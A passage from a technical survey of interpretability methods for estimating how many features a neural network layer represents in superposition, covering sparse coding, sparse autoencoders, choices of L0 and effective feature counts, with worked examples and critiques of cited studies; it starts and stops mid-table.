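| Linear map, every input: sufficient width | $k^2 \ln M$ | 138,000 |

A rough calculation shows why one linear requirement grows with k and the other with k². Random directions have overlaps of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. The sum of k overlaps with random signs is about $\sqrt{k/N}$, and the largest such sum among M features is about $\sqrt{2k \ln M / N}$. Keeping this largest sum below an error ε takes about $2k \ln M/\varepsilon^2$ neurons. In the worst case, k of the largest overlaps have the same sign, so their sum grows as k instead of $\sqrt{k}$, and the required width grows as k².

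The values in the table are not predictions of real widths. With an error of 0.5, the rough calculation gives about 11,000 neurons for a typical input, eight times the value in the table. As Shi and colleagues note, the proof of the necessary width also assumes that k is at most of order log M and that M is large enough. That assumption is doubtful with k = 100 and ln M about 14. The comparison does show that a linear map that must work on every input takes far more neurons than sparse optimisation, so if a linear readout fails, that doesn't prove the layer lacks the feature.

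A network must also compute its features, which takes more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study networks whose output features are logical functions of their input features, such as whether both members of a chosen pair are active. They prove that a network with $N$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $N^2/\log N$ output features. For 4,096 neurons this is about 2 million, again ignoring constant factors. The bound applies to an architecture that can compute any member of a large family of functions, so a network specialised for one of them may need fewer neurons.

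### Learning the directions

Basis pursuit requires a known W. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls this assumption unrealistic for neural networks and turns to sparse coding, which estimates the directions and the feature values together. The estimated directions form a dictionary, which is overcomplete if it contains more directions than the layer has neurons.

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, use a standard objective for sparse coding. Given P activation vectors $x_n$, the algorithm chooses a dictionary matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ and a non-negative code $z_n$ for each vector to minimise

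$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{n=1}^{P}\left(\lVert x_n - W_{\text{dec}} z_n \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z_n \rVert_1\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the code, and λ sets how strongly the objective favours sparse codes. Every dictionary direction has length 1, because otherwise the algorithm could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the code's values.

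A low value of this objective doesn't prove that the dictionary contains the true features. Suppose a layer has two perpendicular features that are often active together, both with value 1. The true directions reconstruct the activation (1, 1) with two non-zero values and an L1 norm of 2. A third direction, halfway between them, reconstructs it with one non-zero value and an L1 norm of 1.41. If the dictionary has room for three directions, adding this one therefore lowers the objective, although the layer has only two features. The dictionary's size isn't an estimate of M either, because the researcher chooses it.

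Recovering the true directions requires further assumptions about the data. Shi and colleagues review results that support recovery and results that limit it. Chen and colleagues (2025) guarantee recovery for one type of sparse autoencoder if the activations follow a particular statistical model. Cui and colleagues (2025) find that, in the cases they analyse, the best solution recovers the true features only under strict conditions on sparsity. Nobody has shown that a trained language model meets the assumptions of such guarantees.

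There is some evidence that language models are sparse in the required sense. Deng and colleagues applied sparse coding to the token embeddings of BERT, TinyStories and GPT-Neo/GPT-2 models, and found them much sparser than Gaussian data. They also found sparsity in every layer of four BERT models. But their tests on synthetic data suggest that when features greatly outnumber dimensions, even sparse data can look approximately Gaussian, and sparse coding may fail to distinguish it from Gaussian data.

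### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for every input, which is slow for the huge datasets that interpretability researchers use. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a fixed encoder that computes the code in one step. Bereska and colleagues use the basic version:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b) \qquad\qquad x' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z = \sum_{i=1}^{D} z_i d_i$$

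The encoder multiplies the N activations by a D-by-N matrix, adds a bias b and applies a ReLU. Each of the D entries of z is a latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by its direction $d_i$ and adds the results to rebuild the activations. Training reduces the average of the loss

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

This is the sparse coding objective with the encoder's output as the code. Bereska and colleagues also tie the weights by setting $W_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{enc}}^\top$. A latent may match a feature of the network, but the loss doesn't require it to.

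The one-step encoder is weaker than sparse optimisation, so the width of order $k \log(M/k)$ doesn't apply to it. For the pentagon, an encoder with the toy model's scaling of 1.45 and bias of −0.45 gives the correct code for a single active feature with value 1. But a value of 0.5 gives a latent of only 0.28, and a value below 0.31 gives a latent of zero, so the SAE misses the feature. Basis pursuit would recover all of these values exactly. Vompa proposes an SAE with several rounds of learned refinement to reduce the gap between the encoder and sparse optimisation.

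The L1 penalty causes a separate error. If one latent with activation $z$ and a direction of length 1 represents a feature with value $t$, the loss is $(t - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = t - \lambda/2$, so every active value is too low by $\lambda/2$.

The TopK variant avoids this penalty by keeping the K largest latents on each input, setting the rest to zero, and training to minimise the reconstruction error alone. The researcher sets L0, the number of active latents, directly instead of through λ. In the pentagon with one active feature, a TopK encoder with K = 1 needs no bias. It projects the activation onto the five directions and keeps the largest projection, which equals the feature's value whether the feature is strong or weak. With two active features it would discard one, so the method depends on choosing K well.

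### The rank of a sparse code

Bereska and colleagues argue in an appendix against applying the participation ratio to the covariance of an SAE's latents instead of the layer's activations. An SAE has more latents than the layer has neurons, but they argue that expanding N neurons into a larger code gives a covariance matrix with rank at most N, so its eigenvalues can't be used to count more than N features.

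The argument is correct for a linear code. If $z = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b$, the covariance of the code is

$$\Sigma_z = W_{\text{enc}}\,\Sigma_x\,W_{\text{enc}}^\top$$

and its rank can't exceed the rank of $\Sigma_x$, which is at most N. The argument is also correct for the SAE's reconstruction x′, which has only N entries. But it fails for a code after a ReLU, because the ReLU isn't linear, and the SAE that Bereska and colleagues use has one.

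A single neuron provides a counterexample. Let $x = f_1 - f_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are independent features that each equal 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The linear code $(x, -x)$ has two entries, but the second is always the negative of the first, so its covariance matrix has rank 1 and a participation ratio of 1.

Now apply the ReLU. The first latent, ReLU(x), is 1 only when the first feature is active and the second isn't, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The second latent, ReLU(−x), is 1 with the same probability. Each latent has variance 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.0819. They are never active together, so their covariance is 0 − 0.09² = −0.0081. The covariance matrix is

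$$\Sigma_z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0819 & -0.0081 \\ -0.0081 & 0.0819 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues 0.09 and 0.0738. Its rank is 2, and its participation ratio is

$$\frac{(0.09 + 0.0738)^2}{0.09^2 + 0.0738^2} \approx 1.98$$

The spectrum of the code therefore gives a count close to the correct two features, although the layer has only one neuron. If an SAE perfectly recovered M independent features of equal variance, the participation ratio of its code would be exactly M. The participation ratio of a TopK code can also exceed the layer width, because selecting the largest latents is nonlinear.

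The code's covariance also shows which latents vary together, unlike a count based only on each latent's total magnitude. Suppose four latents have equal variance and total magnitude, and two of them always have the same value while the others are independent. The magnitudes give a count of 4. The covariance eigenvalues are in the ratio 2:1:1:0, as in Del Giudice's example, so the rank is 3 and the two soft counts are slightly below 3. If the two matching latents are duplicates of one feature, these lower counts are more accurate.

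But the spectrum also merges different features that tend to occur together. For two latents with equal variance and correlation ρ, the participation ratio is $2/(1+\rho^2)$. A latent for French text and another for the word "le" represent different properties, but they would count as only 1.1 if their correlation were 0.9. The spectrum also doesn't merge narrow latents that split one broader feature. If a feature is active on 10% of inputs and two latents each respond to a different half of those inputs, their correlation is only about −0.05 and the participation ratio is 1.99. A researcher therefore has to examine what the latents respond to before treating correlated ones as duplicates or uncorrelated ones as separate features.

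## Estimating how many features are active on one input

The average number of features active on one input is the sum of all the features' activation probabilities, so it doesn't determine the total number of features. An average of 20 could come from 1,000 features that are each active on 2% of inputs or from 100,000 that are each active on 0.02%. The per-input number still matters because the guarantees for recovering sparse codes depend on it.

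### Hard and soft counts

L0 is the number of non-zero entries in a code z. A soft alternative divides the squared sum of the values by the sum of their squares:

$$s(z) = \frac{\left(\sum_i |z_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i z_i^2}$$

For the code (4, 2, 2, 1, 1), L0 is 5 and the soft count is $10^2/26 \approx 3.8$.

*Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (Lopes, 2012) recommends the soft count because L0 is unstable. Adding 1,000 entries of 0.0001 to the code raises L0 from 5 to 1,005, but the soft count only from 3.85 to 3.92. A stable count can't be a useful upper bound on L0, because an arbitrarily small change can make every entry non-zero. A continuous function that never falls below L0 must therefore always be at least the length of the code.

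*Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (Lopes, 2015) shows that L0 and the soft count are both Hill numbers, of order 0 and order 2, computed from each value's share of the sum. For the same code, the Hill number of order 1 is 4.35. As the order goes to infinity, the Hill number approaches the sum divided by the largest value, which is 2.5 for this code.

### L0 depends on the training settings

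In a TopK SAE, L0 is the K that the researcher chose. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, trained such SAEs with 12,288 latents on GPT-2, which has 768 neurons per layer. At layer 6, L0 was within 0.2 of K when K was 32, 128 or 512. The two differed only when K was very high. With K = 4,096, L0 was about 2,971, presumably because no more latents had positive values.

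A sparsity penalty controls an SAE's L0 indirectly. According to *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on synthetic data, L0 varies nonlinearly with the penalty's strength, and the relationship differs between models. The benchmark therefore includes a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until L0 reaches a target. If an SAE trained this way has an L0 of 50, that value comes from the chosen target and is not evidence about the network.

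The reconstruction error doesn't identify the right K either, because it keeps falling as K rises well past any plausible value. In the layer-6 SAEs, the normalised error was 0.065 at K = 32, 0.026 at 256, 0.009 at 512 and 0.0002 at 1,024. Any 768 linearly independent directions can rebuild every activation in the layer exactly if their coefficients can be positive or negative. An SAE that uses more latents than the layer's 768 neurons, as at K = 1,024, can therefore have a tiny error without having found any features.

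### What happens at the wrong L0

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested whether SAEs with the wrong L0 still find the right features. They used toy data with known features, mostly perpendicular ones, so that interference couldn't cause the errors. Most of their SAEs were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs, so K is an average per input and needn't be a whole number.

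The smallest experiment had five features in 20 dimensions. Each was active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. Another SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct directions, but training moved it away from them. Its latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. This component was negative when the correlations were negative, and absent when the features were uncorrelated.

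An example from the paper's proof shows why training favours mixed directions. Suppose two perpendicular features always have value 1 when active. Feature 1 is active alone on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. The SAE can use only one latent per input.

| Directions of the two latents | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Feature 1; feature 2 | 0.40 |
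| 60–40 mixture of features 1 and 2; feature 2 | 0.15 |
| Feature 1; equal mixture of both | 0 |

The first two rows are from the paper. With the correct directions, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are active. The last row follows from the same set-up, since each kind of input then has its own latent. Training to reduce the error would therefore replace a latent for feature 2 with one for the combination.

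Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a general version for perpendicular features. If inputs sometimes have more than K active features, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. But the proof assumes positive feature values and an SAE without biases. Under these assumptions, the error always falls when a latent gains a small positive component of the omitted feature, so the proof doesn't explain why negatively correlated features gained negative components. The decoder bias in the trained SAEs probably explains this. The bias can supply an omitted feature's average contribution, so the latents only have to correct for inputs where the feature is more or less common than average.

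A larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most frequent features were especially bad. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were correct. Setting L0 too low was worse than setting it too high.

Starting with an L0 that was too low was also harder to undo than starting with one that was too high. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end.

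These results undermine the common practice of comparing SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. With an L0 of 5, the SAE with mixed latents had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE with exactly the true directions, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88, so this comparison would favour the wrong dictionary.

### Searching for the right L0

In a language model the true L0 is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a diagnostic that needs only the decoder. It is the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions:

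$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{D(D-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

If many latents contain a component of the same feature, their directions overlap and the average cosine similarity between latents rises. If two latents contain the shared feature with coefficients $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine similarity is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. The researcher trains SAEs at a range of L0 values and looks for the L0 with the lowest average. In the 50-feature experiment, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and the minimum stayed close to 11 when the features had to overlap in 40 dimensions.

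Small amounts of mixing are hard to detect this way. Gemma-2-2b, one of the language models in the paper, has 2,304 activations per layer, and random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. If two latents each contain a shared feature with a coefficient of 0.1, this adds only 0.01 to the cosine between them. The diagnostic also assumes that the true directions are as close to perpendicular as possible. If related features have similar directions, the dictionary with the lowest average absolute cosine might not be the correct one.

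For the language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents. In both models, the diagnostic rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. It had a clear minimum in a layer of Llama-3.2-1b, but in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b it was nearly flat over a long range above the sharp rise. Sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier performs when it can use only a few latents, also gave its best results at around 200. This agreement matters because probing uses labelled data and doesn't depend on the decoder's geometry. Most of the publicly available SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100.

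Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the diagnostic to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low, and combining it with tests such as probing. A version that adjusts L0 automatically during training worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

The correct L0 depends on the dictionary's size. When the SAE for the 50-feature data had only 25 latents, the best L0 fell from 11 to 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features. Even if an L0 of 200 is correct for a dictionary of 32,768 latents, it would not show that the network has 200 active features per input, because a larger dictionary might need more than 200 latents on each input.

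There may also be no single L0 that is right for all latents. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, an SAE with an L0 of 750 showed signs that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, may avoid this problem. They performed much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0. On the toy data, a JumpReLU SAE's L0 stayed near the true value of 11 across a wide range of penalty strengths, so this is the only case here in which L0 behaves somewhat like a measurement.

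### Estimating the count from the activation's length

Another approach starts from the length of the activation vector. Under the linear feature model with directions of length 1, expanding the squared length gives

$$\lVert x \rVert^2 = \sum_i f_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i f_j \,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

If the directions are perpendicular, the second sum is zero and the squared length equals the sum of the squared feature values. If they are nearly perpendicular, the second sum is small as long as its terms mostly cancel. For k active features with value 1 and random directions, its magnitude is typically about $k\sqrt{2/N}$. In a layer of 768 neurons, the squared length therefore typically differs from k by about 5%, whatever k is.

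The terms don't cancel if the overlaps between active features tend to have the same sign. Suppose 50 features are active with value 1 and every pair has an overlap of 0.02. The second sum is then 50 × 49 × 0.02 = 49, which almost doubles the squared length, from 50 to 99. Overlaps can also make the squared length too small. In the pentagon, when features 1 and 3 are active with value 1, it is 0.38 instead of 2.

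Lee and colleagues prove a bound on this error. If no two of the M directions overlap by more than ε, the squared length differs from the sum of squared values by at most a fraction ε(M − 1) of that sum. When features outnumber neurons, the Welch bound forces ε to be at least 1/(M − 1), so this fraction is at least 1. Their result therefore puts no upper limit on the sum of squared values in this case.

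An intermediate step of the proof gives the more useful result that the error is at most a fraction ε(s − 1), where s is the soft count of the feature values. For 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions, ε is at least 0.035, so this guarantee can be informative only if s is below about 30.

Even a perfect estimate of the sum of squares isn't a count. A sum of 100 could come from 100 features with value 1, 25 with value 2 or 4 with value 5. To get a count, the researcher has to divide by the average squared value of an active feature:

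$$k \approx \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{\text{average of } f_i^2 \text{ over the active features}}$$

For the values (4, 2, 2, 1, 1), the sum of squares is 26 and the average square is 5.2, so dividing the sum by the average gives the correct count of 5. Assuming that every active feature has value 1 would give 26. Lee and colleagues state the result as a count only for features that are always 0 or 1. The typical value can also change with depth. They cite evidence that activations in the residual stream get longer in later layers, so an estimate that assumes a fixed feature value would rise from layer to layer even if the true count didn't. A single massive activation of 8,000 would add 64 million to the squared length.

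Lee and colleagues use the relationship to choose the number of latents separately for each input. Their top-AFA method takes the feature sizes from the SAE itself:

1. Compute all the latents and sort them by size.
2. Add up their squares, starting with the largest.
3. Stop where the square root of the total is closest to the activation's length.
4. Set the remaining latents to zero.

If the sorted latents are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 and the activation has length 5, the running totals are 16, 20, 24, 25 and 26, so the method keeps four. During training, an extra loss term penalises differences between the length of the code and the length of the activation. The method removes K, but the strength of this extra term then has a large effect on L0. For layer 6 of GPT-2, Lee and colleagues report:

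| Strength of the extra term | L0 | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 2,344 | 0.0002 |
| 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.0002 |
| 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.029 |
| 1/128 | 315 | 0.132 |

They recommend 1/32, a common value for auxiliary terms in SAE training, and say the choice needs further explanation. At 1/32, the error is about the same as that of a BatchTopK SAE with half as many active latents. At 1/128, the error is twice that of a TopK SAE with only 32 active latents.

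An L0 of about 2,000 is also implausible as a count of active features in a layer with 768 neurons. In general, an activation is guaranteed to have only one code with k active features only if the layer has at least 2k neurons, or about 4,000 here. Many different codes with that many active features could produce the same activation, so matching the activation's length doesn't show that the SAE chose the right code.

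*SoftSAE* (2026) describes a more recent method that learns to choose how many latents to use on each input. This number correlates closely with the complexity of images and texts. The correlation suggests that the method can rank inputs by how many features they activate, but it doesn't show that the counts are accurate, because counts that were always three times too high would have the same correlation.

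### Are activations sparse at all?

All these methods assume that each activation combines only a few features. Deng and colleagues tested this assumption in 2023. They fitted a dictionary by sparse coding and compared four measures of how sparse the resulting codes were:

- L0, averaged over the inputs.
- The final value of the sparse coding objective.
- The average coefficient norm, which is the average sum of the code's values divided by the average largest value. For (4, 2, 2, 1, 1) alone, it is 10/4 = 2.5.
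- The normalised loss, which is the final objective divided by λ and by the average largest value. With perfect reconstruction it equals the average coefficient norm, and any reconstruction error raises it.

The first test of the measures used synthetic data with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions. Active features had values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the correct result for the last two measures was half the number of active features. Both were accurate up to about 20 and then levelled off, so they can't distinguish moderately dense codes from very dense ones. L0 was too high, and the final objective changed with the scale of the data.

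The controls were three kinds of data without sparse features: Gaussian data, data with random directions and heavy-tailed lengths, and data with a random sign in every coordinate. The average coefficient norm and the normalised loss separated the sparse data from all three. L0 did not reliably separate it from the heavy-tailed data, and the final objective failed on the Gaussian data.

The finding that token embeddings are much sparser than Gaussian data is based on the normalised loss, whose values for the embeddings were within the range where it had been accurate. These values rose with the embedding size, but more slowly than the size did. In the BERT models, the embedding layer was the sparsest, and sparsity decreased with depth before increasing again in the last layers.

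One weakness of the Gaussian comparison is that a standard Gaussian has equal variance in every direction, while language model activations often have very uneven spectra. Gaussian data with most of its variance in ten directions could also be rebuilt from about ten dictionary entries, so it would look sparse by these measures without containing any sparse features. A stricter control would use Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations, as Ansuini and colleagues did for intrinsic dimension. Deng and colleagues' results are therefore consistent with sparse features but don't rule out an uneven spectrum as the cause.

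### Estimating sparsity without recovering the code

In compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, recovery methods usually need the signal's sparsity as a setting. Counting the non-zero entries of the recovered signal can therefore be circular, just as reading L0 from a TopK SAE is. Lopes avoids this by estimating the soft count directly from random measurements, each a randomly weighted sum of the signal's entries.

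1. Take some measurements with random numbers from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. The median absolute measurement estimates the sum of the signal's absolute values.
2. Take other measurements with Gaussian random numbers. The average squared measurement estimates the sum of its squared values.
3. Square the first estimate and divide it by the second.

For the signal (4, 2, 2, 1, 1), the two estimates approach 10 and 26 as the number of measurements grows, which gives a soft count of 3.8. The method doesn't assume that the signal is sparse. The relative error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the number of measurements n, however long the signal is, so a few hundred measurements could be enough for a signal with a million entries.

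In a network, the signal would be the vector of feature values, each neuron would be one measurement, and the entries of W would be the multipliers. But training sets W, so the researcher doesn't choose the multipliers. W is also the same for every input and may be adapted to the features that occur together. Even if its entries looked like independent Gaussian numbers, they would give only the sum of the squared feature values, as in the method based on the activation's length. The sum of absolute values requires Cauchy measurements.

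New random measurements of the activations would estimate the soft count of the activation vector itself, which is the effective number of active neurons, not active features.

Lopes proves that the randomness is essential. With fewer fixed measurements than the signal has entries, any estimator has a relative error of at least order 1 on some signals, even without noise. In the pentagon, for example, features 1 and 3 together can produce the same activation as feature 2 alone, so an estimator given only this activation can't return the correct count in both cases. The theorem is about the worst signals. A network's usual inputs may be easier, but an estimator for them would need assumptions about which features occur together and how large their values are.

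## Counting features by their share of activation magnitude

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives two easy counts. The number of latents active on one input is far too low to count all the features, and the number ever active includes many latents that almost never activate. Bereska and colleagues propose a count between the two, the number of effective features, F. They add up each latent's activation over a whole dataset and take the Hill number of order 1 of the totals, so latents that activate more often or more strongly have more weight.

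### The calculation

The method has six steps:

1. Record the layer's activations on P inputs.
2. Encode each activation vector with an SAE trained on that layer. Latent i has the value $z_{n,i}$ on input n.
3. Add up each latent's absolute values over all the inputs.
4. Divide each total by the sum of the totals to get the latent's share $p_i$.
5. Take the exponential of the entropy of the shares to get F.
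6. Divide F by the layer's width N to get effective features per neuron, ψ.

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_n |z_{n,i}|}{\sum_j \sum_n |z_{n,j}|} \qquad F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right) \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons and its SAE has five latents, with total activation magnitudes of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so F is about 3.6 and ψ is about 1.8. The fifth latent is dead (never active), so it adds nothing to F. Bereska and colleagues use activations instead of decoder weights because a dead latent can still have a decoder direction of full length.

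F ranges from 1 to D, the number of latents. The formula for F doesn't include the layer's width, N, so F can exceed N, unlike the participation ratio of the activations.

In a convolutional network, each channel has a value at every position in the image. The method treats each position as a separate input and sets N to the number of channels. A texture that fills the image therefore gets a much larger share than an equally strong feature that appears at only one position.

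### Why magnitude instead of frequency or squares

The SAE's L1 penalty adds λ to the loss for each unit of activation, so training gives a latent more activation only if this reduces the reconstruction error by enough to offset the added penalty. Bereska and colleagues interpret the total activation as a limited budget and a latent's share as its part of that budget. They reject activation frequency as a measure because it ignores how strong an activation is, squared activations because they give too much weight to outliers, and maximum activation because it ignores how often the latent is active.

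A small example compares the first three options over 1,000 inputs:

| Latent | Inputs where active | Value when active | Share by frequency | Share by magnitude | Share by squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and strong | 100 | 1 | 49.8% | 83.3% | 49.8% |
| Common and weak | 100 | 0.1 | 49.8% | 8.3% | 0.5% |
| Rare and very strong | 1 | 10 | 0.5% | 8.3% | 49.8% |

The order-1 count is 2.06 by frequency, 1.76 by magnitude and 2.06 by squares. Frequency and squares each give almost no weight to one latent, but it is a different latent in each case.

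The mathematical argument for the budget interpretation contains an error. Bereska and colleagues state that, at the optimum, a latent's activation equals 1/λ times the projection of the unexplained part of the activation vector onto the latent's direction. If this projection is r and the direction has length 1, the correct value is r − λ/2, as in the earlier calculation of the L1 penalty's error. With λ = 0.1 and r = 1, the optimal activation is 0.95, while their formula gives 10. The activation still increases with the latent's contribution, so the general idea still holds. But subtracting λ/2 from every active latent shrinks weak activations by a larger fraction than strong ones, which distorts the shares.

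The distortion also depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose two perpendicular features are active equally often, one with value 1 and the other with value 0.1, and λ is 0.1. An ideal code would then give the following results:

| Activations | Latent values | F |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.45 and 0 | 1.00 |
| Original | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.22 |
| Doubled | 1.95 and 0.15 | 1.29 |
| Any scale, no penalty | in the ratio 10:1 | 1.36 |

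The features and their relative sizes are the same in every row. Real SAEs make both kinds of error shown here. Cui, Zhang and colleagues write in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that standard SAEs generally fail to recover the true features because some features shrink and others vanish.

Squares are also easier to defend than this argument implies. If the decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1, a latent's sum of squared activations is its contribution to the squared length of the reconstructions, and the reconstruction error is also a squared length. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different random seeds by weighting latents by their share of the total energy, a term that normally refers to squared values. Groups of low-energy latents still accounted for a substantial part of the difference between SAEs, so latents with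 small shares can still matter for some questions. Magnitude is a reasonable compromise between frequency and squares, but the theory doesn't uniquely justify it.

### Validation on toy models

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models, each with 20 features and 5 neurons. Sparsity ranged from 0.001 to 0.999, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. They calculated reference values for superposition from the models' weights. They recorded 10,000 activation vectors from each model and trained an SAE with 40 latents and λ = 0.1 on them, as they would have to for a network with unknown features.

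| Measure | Source of the numbers | Correlation with the reference values |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Toy model weights | 0.99 |
| Squared length per neuron | Toy model weights | 0.99 |
| Entropy | SAE activations | 0.94 |

Squared length per neuron failed when calculated from the SAE's weights, giving values of 0.1–0.7 instead of the expected 1–4. The entropy measure stayed accurate for most SAE settings, but its correlation fell when λ was 10, which suppressed features, and when the dictionary was either too small for the features or very large.

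This is good evidence that an SAE can recover information about superposition from activations alone, but it is a weak test of F as a count. The correlation could be high even if every value of F were wrong by the same factor. Sparsity was also the main difference between the models, so any quantity that rose steadily with sparsity could have correlated well.

The toy models don't test the weighting by magnitude either. All 20 features have the same sparsity and distribution of values, and importance affects only which of them the network keeps. If the SAE recovers the kept features, their shares are nearly equal and F is close to a plain count. In a language model, a few latents have large shares and thousands have tiny ones, so F and a plain count can differ greatly. A stricter test would use toy features with very different frequencies.

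### Dropout, compiled programs and grokking

Bereska and colleagues describe their applications of the measure as preliminary and exploratory. The first concerns dropout, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training. Networks can protect a feature against dropout by spreading it over several neurons. This makes the neurons more polysemantic, so one might expect superposition to increase too.

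They trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on three parity tasks. Each input has 12 data bits, four per task, plus three entries that select a task. The network must report whether the selected task's four bits contain an odd number of ones. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, F fell steadily, by up to 50%, and the fall was sharpest in narrow networks. They attribute the fall to redundant copies, which use up capacity and leave room for fewer features. Accuracy fell too, so the networks with heavy dropout may instead have failed to learn some of the features.

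The second application uses Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program reverses sequences of up to five symbols, and another sorts them. The researchers compressed the activations into fewer and fewer dimensions and measured F at each width. For reversal, F was about 12 in the original 45 dimensions, so ψ was about 0.3. For sorting, F was about 10. Transformers trained from scratch on the same tasks gave the same counts. As the width fell towards these values, ψ rose to 1. Below them, F fell with the width, and performance got worse and then collapsed.

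Bereska and colleagues conclude that these networks resist superposition, probably because the programs use most of their features on every input. A ψ of 1 or less wouldn't prove this by itself. In the earlier example of 1,000 features in which ten hold half of the total magnitude, F is about 199. In a layer of 512 neurons, those features would give a ψ of only 0.39, even with nearly two features per neuron. The loss of performance is better evidence, because it shows that the compressed networks no longer had room for everything the programs require. The team had hoped to validate the measure on the compiled programs at many levels of superposition, but couldn't because ψ never rose above 1.

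The third application is grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to answer new examples correctly long after it has fitted its training data. The network had 48 hidden neurons and learned to add two numbers modulo 53 from 40% of the possible pairs. F dropped sharply when the network began to generalise, and it had a correlation of 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, which estimates model complexity from how the loss changes around the trained weights. The coefficient declined more smoothly than F.

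The sharp drop fits the idea that the network replaces a large table of memorised answers with a compact rule. But the experiment used one random seed. The reported significance of the correlation (p < 0.001) is also hard to interpret, because successive checkpoints of one training run aren't independent observations.

### Two counts for one layer of Pythia-70M

The largest model in the study is Pythia-70M, a small language model whose layers each output 512 activations. Bereska and colleagues used existing SAEs with 32,768 latents for the outputs of every attention and MLP (feed-forward) block, and for the residual stream. They summed each latent's activations over all the tokens in 20,000 texts. The effective feature count, F, was highest for the MLP outputs, lower for the residual stream, and lowest for the attention outputs. It rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, and rose again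 before a final decline.

The paper gives two different values for the layer with the highest count, "MLP 1":

| Quantity | Value | Multiple of the width |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents, in the text | 21,000 | 41 |
| F, in the text | 5,600 | 11 |
| F, in a figure caption | 10,000 | 20 |

The text also gives a compression of 20 times for MLP 1, which agrees with the caption but not with 5,600. Bereska and colleagues don't reconcile the two values. Layer numbering wouldn't explain the discrepancy, because the text and the caption both use the label MLP 1. That label may refer to the second MLP, since the appendix numbers the layers from 0 to 5. Both values are well above 512, so the SAE uses many more latents than the layer has neurons whichever value is right. The discrepancy could affect a comparison with another model, since the two values differ by a factor of 1.8.

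The paper reports that F stops rising after about 20,000 samples. If these samples are the 20,000 texts, there was no further data to show whether the plateau continues.

Both values of F differ from 21,000 because the weighting reduces the influence of rarely active latents. An unweighted count can become very large. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports 82,525 latents in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, and concludes that the model represents at least that many biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions, or more than 70 per dimension. But this total covers 18 layers. The average is about 4,600 latents per layer, or four times the width, and the same concept may appear in several layers.

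As further evidence of superposition, the same paper cites the finding that only 0.2% of the latents have a cosine above 0.7 with any of a layer's 50 leading axes. Features without superposition could also fail this test, because at most two perpendicular directions can have a cosine above 0.7 with the same axis. Out of 1,152 perpendicular features, at most 100 would pass.

### Adversarial training

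An adversarial example is an input with a small change designed to make a network err. One hypothesis is that superposition makes networks vulnerable to these examples, because small changes along many overlapping directions can add up to a large error in a feature. If so, adversarial training, which trains the network on such inputs, should reduce superposition.

Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers of several sizes. They trained each network at several attack strengths, trained a separate SAE on each layer, with four times as many latents as the layer had neurons, and measured how F changed with attack strength.

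| Networks | Change in F with adversarial training |
|---|---|
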